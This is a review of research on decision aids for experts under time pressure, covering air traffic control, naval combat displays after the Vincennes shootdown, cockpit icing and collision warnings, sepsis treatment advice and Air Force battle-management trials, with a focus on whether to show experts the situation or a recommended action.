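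The scenario had four aircraft. Two were flying at the same height on routes that crossed at a right angle, and they would reach the crossing together after six minutes unless a controller acted. The other two flew 1,000 feet above and below, which made a climb or descent an awkward solution. The researchers sorted the controllers' comments into 16 cues and three stages of the work.

- In finding the conflict, the controllers largely agreed. Twelve of the 13 mentioned flight level, which is the aircraft's height.
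- In looking for a solution, they drew on 11 different pieces of information. Twelve mentioned how close the aircraft would come to each other, which a software tool calculated for them. Seven mentioned the point at which an aircraft would want to start its descent, seven its planned route, and four the wind.
- In monitoring the solution, nine went back to the predicted distance.

Controllers also differed on when to act. Four wanted to solve the conflict as early as possible. About as many would decide based on how busy they were, since the gap between the aircraft might widen without any action.

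Because of these differences, an advisor that proposed solutions from one fixed set of cues would match the thinking of only some controllers, though a single display could help nearly all of them detect conflicts. Controllers in the study also worked out the likely descent point in their heads from an aircraft's height and its distance from its destination, and software could do that for them.

The replay helps controllers remember what they did, but they may still be unable to report their thinking accurately. A marker shows where a controller looked, not how they interpreted what they saw. Hardly anyone mentioned speed, perhaps because it did not matter in so simple a conflict or because it was too obvious to mention. Controllers also named more cues the longer they spent on the video, which could mean that they were remembering more or that they were constructing explanations. Meyer and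 colleagues conclude that choosing a solution is the hardest step because it involves the most cues, but it may only be the step with the most to talk about. They treat the cues as hypotheses for later tests and acknowledge that 13 controllers are too few to establish the full range. The blocked heights also pushed people towards turning an aircraft, so other conflicts would probably produce a different list.

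### The Navy's analysis after the Vincennes

The US Navy took this kind of analysis all the way to a working display and a test with experienced officers. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, having mistaken it for an attacker, and killed everyone on board. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. (The programme's main paper on the display misprints the year of the shooting as 1986.)

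Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe a second disaster that motivated the programme. The commander of the USS Stark judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat and held his fire. The aircraft attacked and killed members of his crew. A system that only made crews quicker to shoot might have saved the Stark but would not have saved the airliner, so the designers had to help officers tell the two situations apart.

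The Vincennes case also showed how hard existing screens could make it to notice a change in altitude. The team had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people at separate displays reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, but the ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing. The screens showed only the current altitude, as a number. To notice a descent, an officer had to remember that a contact had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and compare that with its current 10,000, while doing the same for several other contacts.

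The programme studied the commanding officer and the tactical action officer in the ship's combat information centre. Analysts went through 14 real incidents and found 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgments about what was going on. The officers made about 87% of those judgments by feature matching, comparing what they saw with situations they knew. For nearly all the rest, they built a story to explain conflicting or missing evidence. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) puts story building at 12%, and Hutchins and colleagues round it to 13%.

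The other 80 decisions were about what to do, and the officers compared several options in about 5% of them. Twenty of the 80 were meant to settle the incident. In the rest, the officers were trying to get more information, manage their resources or move into a better position. An advisor that recommended only the final action would have addressed about one in nine of all the decisions. Some of the analysts also worked with Klein on Navy incidents, so the percentages are not independent support for his model. But a designer mainly needs the order of importance, and the gap between 87% and 12% is wide.

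The researchers then watched six pairs of officers each handle four simulated scenarios with displays like those already in use. The scenarios lasted about 25 minutes and had 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention, besides background traffic. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure or an action the rules of engagement called for. Officers forgot track numbers (the number a ship gives each radar contact) or confused them, for example 7003 with 7033. They attributed one contact's behaviour to another, and some kept their first judgment of a contact regardless of what they learned later. The designers drew a second list of requirements from these errors, because a display that matched the way experts think would still fail if it overloaded their memory.

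### What each part of the display was for

The designers aimed to rearrange data the ship already had. They chose not to filter it, partly because officers who saw earlier versions wanted the raw data available before deciding to fire. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the modules as situation displays, although the response manager also names actions.

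| Module | Difficulty it addressed | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Numbers were hard to pick out | Labelled current data on one contact, with the system's own judgment of threat or non-threat |
| Track profile | Officers had to remember a contact's earlier height and distance | A plot of its height and distance over time, with the reach of its weapons and of the ship's |
| Response manager | Officers forgot required actions or took them late | Each planned action as a bar from the earliest to the latest useful moment, and which ones the crew had taken |
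| Basis for assessment | Officers held on to a first judgment | Evidence for and against the current judgment, and the assumptions it needed |
| Comparison to norms | Officers had to match many features to a known type | Coloured squares showing whether each feature fitted a threat, did not fit, or was unknown |
| Track priority list and alerts | Officers fixed on one contact and missed others | Contacts in order of urgency, with the latest alert on each |

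The track profile supports feature matching most directly. When an officer selects a contact, the display replays its whole path, so the officer can see whether it is climbing. The plot also marks each weapon's range, so the officer can see whether the contact is within it without having to recall the distance. The Vincennes crew misjudged whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which they would have been able to see at a glance on this display.

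The response manager is laid out on a scale of distance from the ship. A pointer marks the contact's current position, and the bars under the pointer show the actions that would be useful now. The designers took these actions from the ship's battle orders, so the module displays an existing plan rather than generating a new one. They hoped it would keep track of unfinished tasks without reducing the officer to following a checklist.

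The basis for assessment module is for the rarer cases in which the evidence conflicts. To call a contact a threat, the officer may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon. Writing that assumption down gives the officer something to check, perhaps by sending a friendly aircraft to look. The module also lists evidence against the current judgment, which is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports a view already held. The officer in the house fire table would not have needed this module, because he had neither the time nor the need to build a story before he got his crew out.

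### What the test found

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert teams, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. After training and two practice runs, each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios crowded with contacts whose intentions were unclear. The teams used only their usual displays in two scenarios and added the new display in the other two, in varied order.

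The researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the new display named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference by the end, probably because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. An early gain is more useful than a late one because it leaves a commander with more possible responses.

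Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or illuminate more contacts (point a fire-control radar at them). Both acts are provocative, and an increase would have been alarming after the Vincennes. The designers had also hoped that well-informed crews would hold back from provocation for longer, but the count of these acts did not show that. Several experts objected that the count was a poor measure, since a commander may have good reasons for not warning a particular aircraft.

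The teams' conversations suggest how the display helped. Officers spoke less overall and exchanged fewer readings aloud. They asked fewer questions about a contact's speed, height and electronic signals, all of which the display showed, but as many as before about its position on the map, because the tested version had no link to the map. This pattern is good evidence that they used the display. Observers also checked each minute whether the officers were attending to it, and they were in 66% of the samples. Officers rated its usefulness at almost 6 out of 7, and found the text-heavy parts, especially the list of alerts, harder to use than the graphic ones.

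The comparison-to-norms module failed. It applied the analysis most literally, since officers mostly match features and the module did the matching for them. Officers did not like it or use it as the designers intended, and the next version left it out. Morrison and colleagues do not explain why. A plausible reason is that experts already match features quickly and well, but needed the information to match, which the track profile gave them. Colour-coded verdicts on eight separate features may also break up a pattern that an expert sees whole.

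Part of the failed module was still useful. An officer could slide the cursor over a square and read, for example, which radar a contact was using, which aircraft carried that radar, and which missile the aircraft might have. Previously, the officer had to ask another team member. The number of questions about electronic signals fell, as the researchers had predicted, and they credited this readout. The later version put electronic and identification data in the track summary, so the designers could keep this information without the matching.

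The officers' requests changed the design in other ways. They wanted the map joined to the display and more contacts in the priority list, because they judged each contact in relation to the others. They also wanted to overrule the system's priorities and threat judgments. According to the researchers, officers settle a contact's priority and then use that conclusion to interpret the next piece of data, so a priority they cannot change blocks the rest of their reasoning.

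### What the test could not show

The researchers lacked the resources to measure the modules separately. They know how long officers looked at each module and how the officers rated it, but not which module produced the earlier recognition or the timely defence. A display with only the track profile might have done as well. The version they tested also lacked the map built into the later, improved design, so the results do not apply directly to that design.

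The study had only eight teams. The tests on the teams' communications have 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 pairs of observations. Observations from the same team are not independent, so these tests overstate the certainty of the result. For the other measures the paper gives only a significance level. Performance was judged against the rules of engagement and the judgment of other experts, so Doherty's objection to treating experts as the standard applies here too. The officers had also had very little practice with the new display. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes plans for the programme's last phase, which would study the display in combination with training.

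The most serious gap in the evaluation is that it did not report what officers did when the system mislabelled a contact. The display ranked the contacts and labelled each one as a threat or not. If it had labelled a climbing airliner as a threat, the evidence against that label would have been on the screen, but nobody knows whether an officer with three minutes to decide would have read it.

*Effective Naturalistic Decision Support for Dynamic Reconfiguration Onboard Modern Aircraft*, a later study of airline pilots by Montano, McDermid and Cairns, did include wrong advice. Thirteen pilots flew a simulator in which a fault forced them to give up one of two critical functions. The system offered two configurations, one of them wrong. With a bare description of the fault, the pilots chose correctly in 15 of 26 decisions, when guessing would get about 13 right. When the system added a diagram,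 they got 20 right. When it also explained its advice and described the consequences, they got 22 right and decided in about 29 seconds instead of 37.

All the pilots saw the three versions in the same order, from least information to most, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The task was also easier than the one a naval officer would face with a mislabelled airliner, because the pilots knew they had to choose between two answers, and the right one was always on the screen.

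## Showing the situation or recommending an action

The Navy's designers mostly chose to show officers the situation and leave the action to them. Human factors researchers call a situation display a status display, and an action recommendation a command display. Ice on an aircraft, for example, can stall the wings or the tailplane, and the remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot whose wings are stalling should lower the nose and add power, while a pilot whose tailplane is stalling should usually pull back and retract the flaps. A situation display would read "ice on the tailplane", while an action recommendation would read "pull back, retract flaps". Both could come from the same sensors and software.

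### Why recognition theory favours showing the situation

For an expert who decides by recognition, the hard part is identifying the type of situation, which a situation display can help with. Once the expert has identified it, the action usually follows.

A bare command gives the pilot an action without the reading of the situation behind it. To check "pull back, retract flaps", the pilot has to work out which situation would make it right, look for signs of that situation, and compare the result with what they had already concluded. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) calls this backward reasoning and describes it as a second task on top of the decision. A pilot with no time for this task can only obey or ignore the command. A command also gives the pilot no expectancies about what should happen next, so if the reading behind it was wrong, the pilot is less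 likely to notice a few seconds later.

This argument assumes that the expert knows what to do once the situation is clear, but a pilot who has never encountered tailplane icing may not know how to respond to it.

### The icing experiment

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested the two kinds of display in 2001. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, giving one group no aid, one a status display and one a command display. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with that kind of icing, when the ice began to matter, and whether the autopilot was on.

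Both aids helped pilots handle icing when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots who used them did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

Backward reasoning would explain why wrong commands did more harm. A pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" can compare the message with how the aircraft feels, but the quickest response to "pull back" is to obey. In unfamiliar icing, the pilot has no stored pattern for comparison. Zhang's experiments with lay people point the same way. When 200 participants used an AI to help guess people's professions from short biographies, they relied on it less appropriately as the guesses got harder.

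The groups were small, and the wrong status display also did harm. An expert who trusts a wrong reading of the situation will go straight to the wrong action. The experiment also predates machine-learned advisors, so it provides little evidence of how pilots would treat a system they had used for months and found nearly always right.

### Flags and recommendations in emergency calls

A newer study, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), tested both forms of the same AI output on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Some saw a recommendation, such as to call the police. Others saw a flag when the model detected a risk of violence.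 The absence of a flag corresponded to a recommendation to send medical help.

The researchers deliberately biased one version of the model so that it suggested the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed such a bias. With the biased recommendations, the odds that clinicians would call the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men. They were also about 1.5 times as high for men described as Muslim as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Non-experts shifted in the same way. The biased flags produced no significant disparity among clinicians or non-experts.

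The table shows how strongly each form of advice influenced people's decisions. An odds ratio of 1 means that advice to call the police made no difference, and 2.74 means it multiplied the odds of calling them by 2.74.

| Who decided | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
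| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags protected people from bad advice partly by making them less likely to follow any advice. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags much less than its recommendations, and non-experts hardly followed flags at all. A flag lowers the rate of harmful switches and probably of helpful ones too, so it improves decisions only if the advice is wrong often enough. The experiment doesn't show whether flags improve decisions overall, because Adam and colleagues measured whether race and religion changed respondents' choices, not whether the choices were right. Respondents were also answering an online survey, not handling a real emergency.

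Describing the situation can also help too little to matter. In a trauma experiment reported in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), information alone did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no support.

### Evidence for and against the expert's own idea

Some researchers want advisors to support the reasoning before a decision. Miller (2023) calls his version evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The person proposes a hypothesis, the tool lists the evidence for and against it, and the person decides or tries another hypothesis. In his sketch of a tool for skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count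 against it.

The idea suits people who already have a first answer, because the evidence bears on that answer. But Miller intends it for infrequent decisions with time to explore, and he expects it to take more mental effort than a recommendation. A commander with less than a minute could not use it in that form. His position paper reports no experiment. Its only data on users come from a talk where three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser who always gives an opinion to one who comments on their own opinions.

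Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, then measured decisions. Their tool gives each fact a weight of evidence for a hypothesis:

weight = log [ P(fact if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact if it is false) ]

Suppose 60% of expensive houses have central air conditioning and 20% of other houses do. The weight of air conditioning as evidence for "expensive" is then log 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis. Lay participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Those who saw the evidence for and against each price made better decisions than those who saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it. They followed wrong predictions less often and rejected right ones slightly more often.

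That advantage may not carry over to other tasks. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared similar designs with 290 lay participants, who judged whether a theme was present in a text. It found the same performance with both approaches, along with a bias that the performance figures did not reveal. Neither experiment involved experts or time pressure.

### Airline pilots choosing where to divert

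Zhang worked with experts, but his early studies collected only their opinions. Four professional pilots told him that an AI might be too inflexible to handle extraordinary situations and might become a burden in them. Eight pilots then commented on two mock-ups of an aid for diversions (landings at an airport other than the planned one). They said they would not trust an AI blindly, but also did not want to question its advice case by case.

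Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, moved to a flight simulator and measured decisions. They gave 32 professional pilots one of four versions of a diversion aid, with eight pilots on each:

- A plain table of nearby airports, with their weather, runways, distance and the fuel left on arrival.
- The same table with up to three recommended airports, available once an emergency began.
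- The table with yellow and red marks on possible problems at each airport, visible in normal flight as well as in an emergency, and no recommendations.
- The marks in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed while the pilots were on their way there. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but did not account for the many other diverted flights that would be heading there too. Only one of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six who had recommendations, four who had the marks and three who had the combination. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant.

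Pilots with no AI support did best, so the aid's marks were not neutral either. The aid marked the slightly wet runways at Berlin in red. Pilots judged the runways good enough, but several found the red hard to ignore, and one said it made him look towards Hanover. Highlighting in a situation display can act as a recommendation, so designers need to set the thresholds for it as carefully as they would choose advice.

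Recommendations alone also did not lead to significantly faster decisions than the marks alone in any scenario. In one, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, though the statistical evidence for that gap was weak. Many of the faster group had already used the marks in normal flight to choose Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it first.

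The study has limits. Its evidence on overreliance comes from one decision by each pilot, because nearly all the pilots chose the same airport in the other two scenarios, with or without AI. The aid ranked airports with a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the aid's greatest value was putting scattered information in one place, which the plain table also did.

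### Reasoning cues, and a result in favour of recommendations

An AI advisor can offer many kinds of information that fall between a bare fact and a command. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* treats an AI interface as a set of separate pieces of information, or cues, and examines how each affects an expert's thinking. The researchers watched six intensive-care teams at work, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud about four complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tried eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of the patient, risk scores, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended plan.

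Pointing out a patient's unusual features led physicians to re-examine the case. The system flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag searched for other signs of heart trouble, concluded that the disease had resolved, and judged that she could take more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre. By contrast, listing the ways in which a patient was typical had no visible influence.

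Merely mentioning a treatment could change what physicians considered. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) mentioned on the screen considered giving them, compared with one of the six who worked without AI. Nine of the 12 gave them. The study recorded how physicians reasoned and what they thought of the cues, but it did not measure whether their decisions improved.

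Several of the same researchers then ran that kind of test, and the more directive advice did better. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. A panel of five sepsis specialists had already graded every possible treatment. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per decision.

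| Advice shown | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers had expected looser advice to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes, but a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. This result contradicts the view that less prescriptive advice is always safer. However, none of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, so the experiment does not show that any of them helped. All three also named treatments, so none was a situation display.

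Physicians dealt with poor recommendations by adapting them. They tended to accept the suggested plan for fluids and adjust the one for vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Treatments one step away from a poor recommendation were far more often optimal than those further away. Physicians who were shown treatments to avoid sometimes gave up a good one because the AI had warned against it.

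Advice is less dangerous when an expert can adjust it, which may explain the difference from the icing experiment. A physician with nearly two minutes can follow a recommendation partway, but a pilot close to a stall has to either pull back or push forward.

### Following the expert's strategy or steering it

Both situation displays and evaluative AI assume that experts' own way of deciding deserves support. Klein concluded that aids should fit the strategy experts already use, because experts ignore aids that impose another. Marvin Cohen, in his chapter on decision aids in the 1993 volume *Decision Making in Action*, agreed that designers should start with that strategy, but thought an aid should also guard people against its known weaknesses. For an expert who decides by recognition, the obvious weakness is holding on to a first reading of the situation after the evidence has turned against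 it.

The two positions differ in practice when an expert's natural method is often wrong. An aid that fits the method helps the expert make the same mistakes sooner. Steering the expert instead requires a standard of good decisions other than the expert's habits, and it takes time and attention that the expert may not have.

In a review of the evidence, Miller warns that techniques designed to override intuition risk losing the benefits of expertise. He cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition clearly outperformed testing hypotheses step by step. In another study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept every explanation open did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This suggests that an advisor could leave the first step to the expert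 and help with the second, for example by showing a reading that does not fit the expert's conclusion. The finding may not hold for veterans, though, and a designer can build such a prompt only after finding out what mistakes experts in that job usually make.

### Commands when seconds remain

Collision-avoidance systems are the strongest case for commands. TCAS, the system used on airliners, tracks nearby aircraft. If one comes too close, TCAS alerts the pilots to the situation by announcing "traffic, traffic". If the danger continues, it gives a command such as "climb" or "descend". According to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, commands usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other.

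Rules for aircraft collision warnings reverse the usual preference for showing the situation. *ACAS Bulletin 19*, from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, tells pilots not to manoeuvre on the traffic announcement alone. The display can mislead them about how the other aircraft is moving, and only a command authorises them to leave the path that air traffic control has cleared. *Follow the TCAS RA*, a notice from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, calls for training pilots to follow the command even when they believe they can see the other aircraft.

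Besides being fast, a command suits this job because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The right action depends on what the other crew will do, and even a pilot who understands the situation well cannot see that out of the window.

In July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 collided over southern Germany. The Boeing's collision-avoidance system announced traffic and, 14 seconds later, commanded a descent, according to the timeline in Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's system commanded a climb, but its crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. According to FlightGlobal, the collision revealed that countries were giving their pilots different advice about whether to follow the system or the controller when the two conflicted.

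Even a well-designed command needs training and a clear rule behind it. A Brazilian government safety notice describes a 12-month Eurocontrol study of 1,184 events in which pilots received commands. The pilots responded correctly to only 38% of the commands that lasted eight seconds or more.

### Choosing by reliability, time left and familiarity

A designer can compare a command with a situation display for the same job. Let p be the share of cases in which the system is right. Let a be the extra benefit of a command over a display when the system is right, and b the extra harm when it is wrong. The command is the better choice when

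p × a > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (a + b).

If a wrong command adds ten times as much harm as a right one adds good, compared with a display, the system must be right more than 91% of the time to justify giving commands. If a right command is no better than a right display, no reliability short of perfection justifies the command, which is close to Sarter and Schroeder's advice. A right command has a greater advantage when only seconds remain, because a pilot may not be able to turn a display into an action in time.

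p has to be estimated from the cases in which the expert needs help. On the records of 6,928 past patients, the sepsis system's recommendations did better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. Familiarity affects b, because an expert who knows the situation is more likely to catch a wrong command, and it affects a, because an expert who doesn't know the situation may not know what to do even when the display is correct. Unfamiliar situations therefore raise both the value of a good recommendation and the danger of a bad one. The rule in the table is based on this reasoning, but no experiment has tested it as a whole.

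| Time left | Reliability on cases like this one | Expert's familiarity | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to check advice | Any | Familiar | The situation, with any recommendation serving to confirm or challenge a plan the expert already has |
| Enough to check advice | High and tested | Unfamiliar | A recommendation that the expert can adjust, together with the reading of the situation behind it |
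| Enough to check advice | Low or unknown | Unfamiliar | The evidence about the situation, including what does not fit, and no action |
| Seconds | Very high, on a narrow task | Either | A command, after an earlier notice of the situation, with training to follow it |
| Seconds | Anything less | Either | At most the one fact the expert lacks |

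## Presenting a recommendation, its alternatives and its reasons

A recommendation for experts who decide by recognition can have the same parts as their own first answer: one workable action, how it should unfold, and what would show that it is failing. The argument for showing more than one action is that experts miss options, as the commander at the overpass missed the rope.

### How many options to show

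Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, built a tool for rerouting flights around bad weather and tried it on 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots used each of three versions. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes on a weather map, and the computer worked out the fuel, time and best altitudes. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third also suggested a route of its own as soon as it found a problem with the original route.

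The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

| Flight | Choice | Sketched only | Could ask for a route | Got a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's route, one of several reasonable ones | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Went the quicker way round the storm, as the computer suggested | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Took the poor route that the computer suggested | 1 | 3 | 4 |
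| 4 | Went the computer's way, slightly quicker but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The computer's advice helped on the second flight. Four of the pilots who had only the sketching tool went south of the storm, where headwinds added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to their flight time. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map.

On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's help did harm. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. Nine of the ten pilots who got this route automatically also worked out a route in another direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the middle group. Several of the nine drew the better western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end.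 They then returned to the computer's route without examining it as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same study, Smith, McCoy and colleagues stress that one design led four times as many pilots to accept the poor route. But that was four pilots against one, in groups of ten, and the difference could easily be chance. The pilots' comments as they worked are better evidence. Pilots who had to draw each leg zoomed in on the storms and talked about what would happen if the forecast was wrong, while those given a ready-made route mostly looked at it on the national map and checked its fuel and time.

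Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route of each class, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, because three routes that all pass north are really one option with small variations. Pilots choosing between two directions would have to look at the weather, and might ask what happens if the forecast is wrong. The team calls this speculation, and warns that pilots may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. Their experiment varied when the computer offered a route, but not how many it offered at once.

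In the sepsis trial described earlier, physicians did somewhat better with one recommended treatment than with two or three options. But they didn't do significantly better with either than with no advice, so the trial is only weak evidence that showing one is better.

### What military trials show about long lists

AI can now produce far more options than anyone can read. In DASH 2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment in matching weapons to targets, two companies' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, so an officer who spent five or six seconds on each solution would need almost half an hour for one problem.

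A longer list also gives the expert more to check. The software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as people, and 70% of one algorithm's recommendations were valid. If errors are independent, three options from that algorithm would all be valid only about a third of the time.

The next trial, DASH 3, covered whole courses of action, such as protecting a disabled ship or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

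The human figure is low partly because of how the Air Force set up the test. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes the colonel in charge saying that the problems took operators outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People also forgot parts of a 20-page briefing, while the company behind the best tool had reworked the same material by hand so that its software could use it. Like the fire companies at the oil station, the operators had no patterns to draw on, and ready-made plans are very useful in that position. One officer described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on.

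Neither account covers how many options an officer can use, or whether officers chose better from a longer list. The colonel wants many plans because they keep options open as the situation develops. That is a good reason for the software to hold alternatives in reserve and show one when the first plan stops being possible, but they don't all need to be on the screen.

These findings suggest the following defaults, though no trial has compared them directly.

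- With seconds to act, show one action.
- With a minute or more and a familiar situation, show one action. Add a second only if it is of a different class and would be better under a condition the expert can check.
- With more time and an unfamiliar situation, show the best action of each class, up to about three, and leave the expert a way to build another.

The order of the options matters too, because the first can become the default. On the third flight, pilots who found a fault in their own route went back to the one the computer had shown first. Ranking the options by score would strengthen that effect. With two options, a line saying when each is better ("north if the storm stays put, south if it keeps moving") gives the expert a condition to check instead of a rank. Layton and colleagues did not vary the order, so these points about order are inferences from what their pilots did.

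### Advice in the expert's own style

A good action may still not be the one a particular expert would choose. On the fourth flight, ten of the 30 pilots made the defensible choice to go south of the storm, giving up about three minutes and 2% of their fuel to stay further from it. A conformal recommendation matches the way the individual expert would have solved the problem. The rationale is that experts distrust advice that reaches a sound result by an unfamiliar method, and take longer to check it.

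*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of matching a recommendation to the expert's own solution. Sixteen experienced air traffic controllers first solved conflicts between aircraft by hand in a simulator, by turning one or changing its speed. They saw each scenario several times, rotated and with new place names so that they would not recognise it. A few weeks later, they returned and received suggestions that the researchers presented as automation. Half of the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half were a colleague's solution, which was different but also safe. Controllers had 15 seconds to respond to each.

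| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The controllers also agreed more with their own solutions, and none reported recognising one. Both kinds of advice were safe, so the difference in acceptance comes from whether the advice matched the controller's own solution, not from its quality. But controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. If they would reject a quarter of any workable advice, the difference in style explains fewer than half of their rejections of colleagues' solutions.

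Controllers accepted more of every kind of advice in heavy traffic, 75% overall compared with 57% in light traffic. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate it under time pressure. High acceptance can therefore mean that the advice is good, that it looks familiar, or that the expert is too busy to check. The simulation was also artificial, since it ran at four times real speed and controllers could not change an aircraft's height.

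### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations for why controllers had rejected their own solutions when they believed a machine had produced them. They studied 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees.

The first was that controllers do not solve the same problem the same way each time. All 14 solved one conflict four times, with the repeats hidden among other conflicts. Seven always sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. In the larger analysis in his thesis, Westin also found that controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as passing in front or behind, and inconsistent about details, such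 as the direction and size of the turn.

The second explanation was bias against machines. To test it, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from a controller and some from automation. The test failed because the controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the two sets were identical.

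The third was that controllers could not see why the system proposed a manoeuvre. The nine trainees each used a simple diagram and a richer one. They said the richer one was easier to understand, but they accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal recommendations and 12 of 18 others. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, a separate paper on a trainee experiment of this design, also found that conformal advice had no significant effect, which is unsurprising with nine people and a difference of two recommendations.

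Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three explanations. Replaying exactly what a controller did on one occasion, down to the number of degrees, reproduces that occasion more than the controller's style. Some controllers may also have remembered their earlier solution as a poor one. The lesson for designers is to match the broad choices an expert makes every time and leave the details open.

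### The MAHALO trials

The first experiments only imitated an advisor by replaying recordings. The EU-funded MAHALO project built real ones and tried them in 2022 with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom gave usable data. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe three sources of advice:

- a personal model of how each controller had solved practice conflicts;
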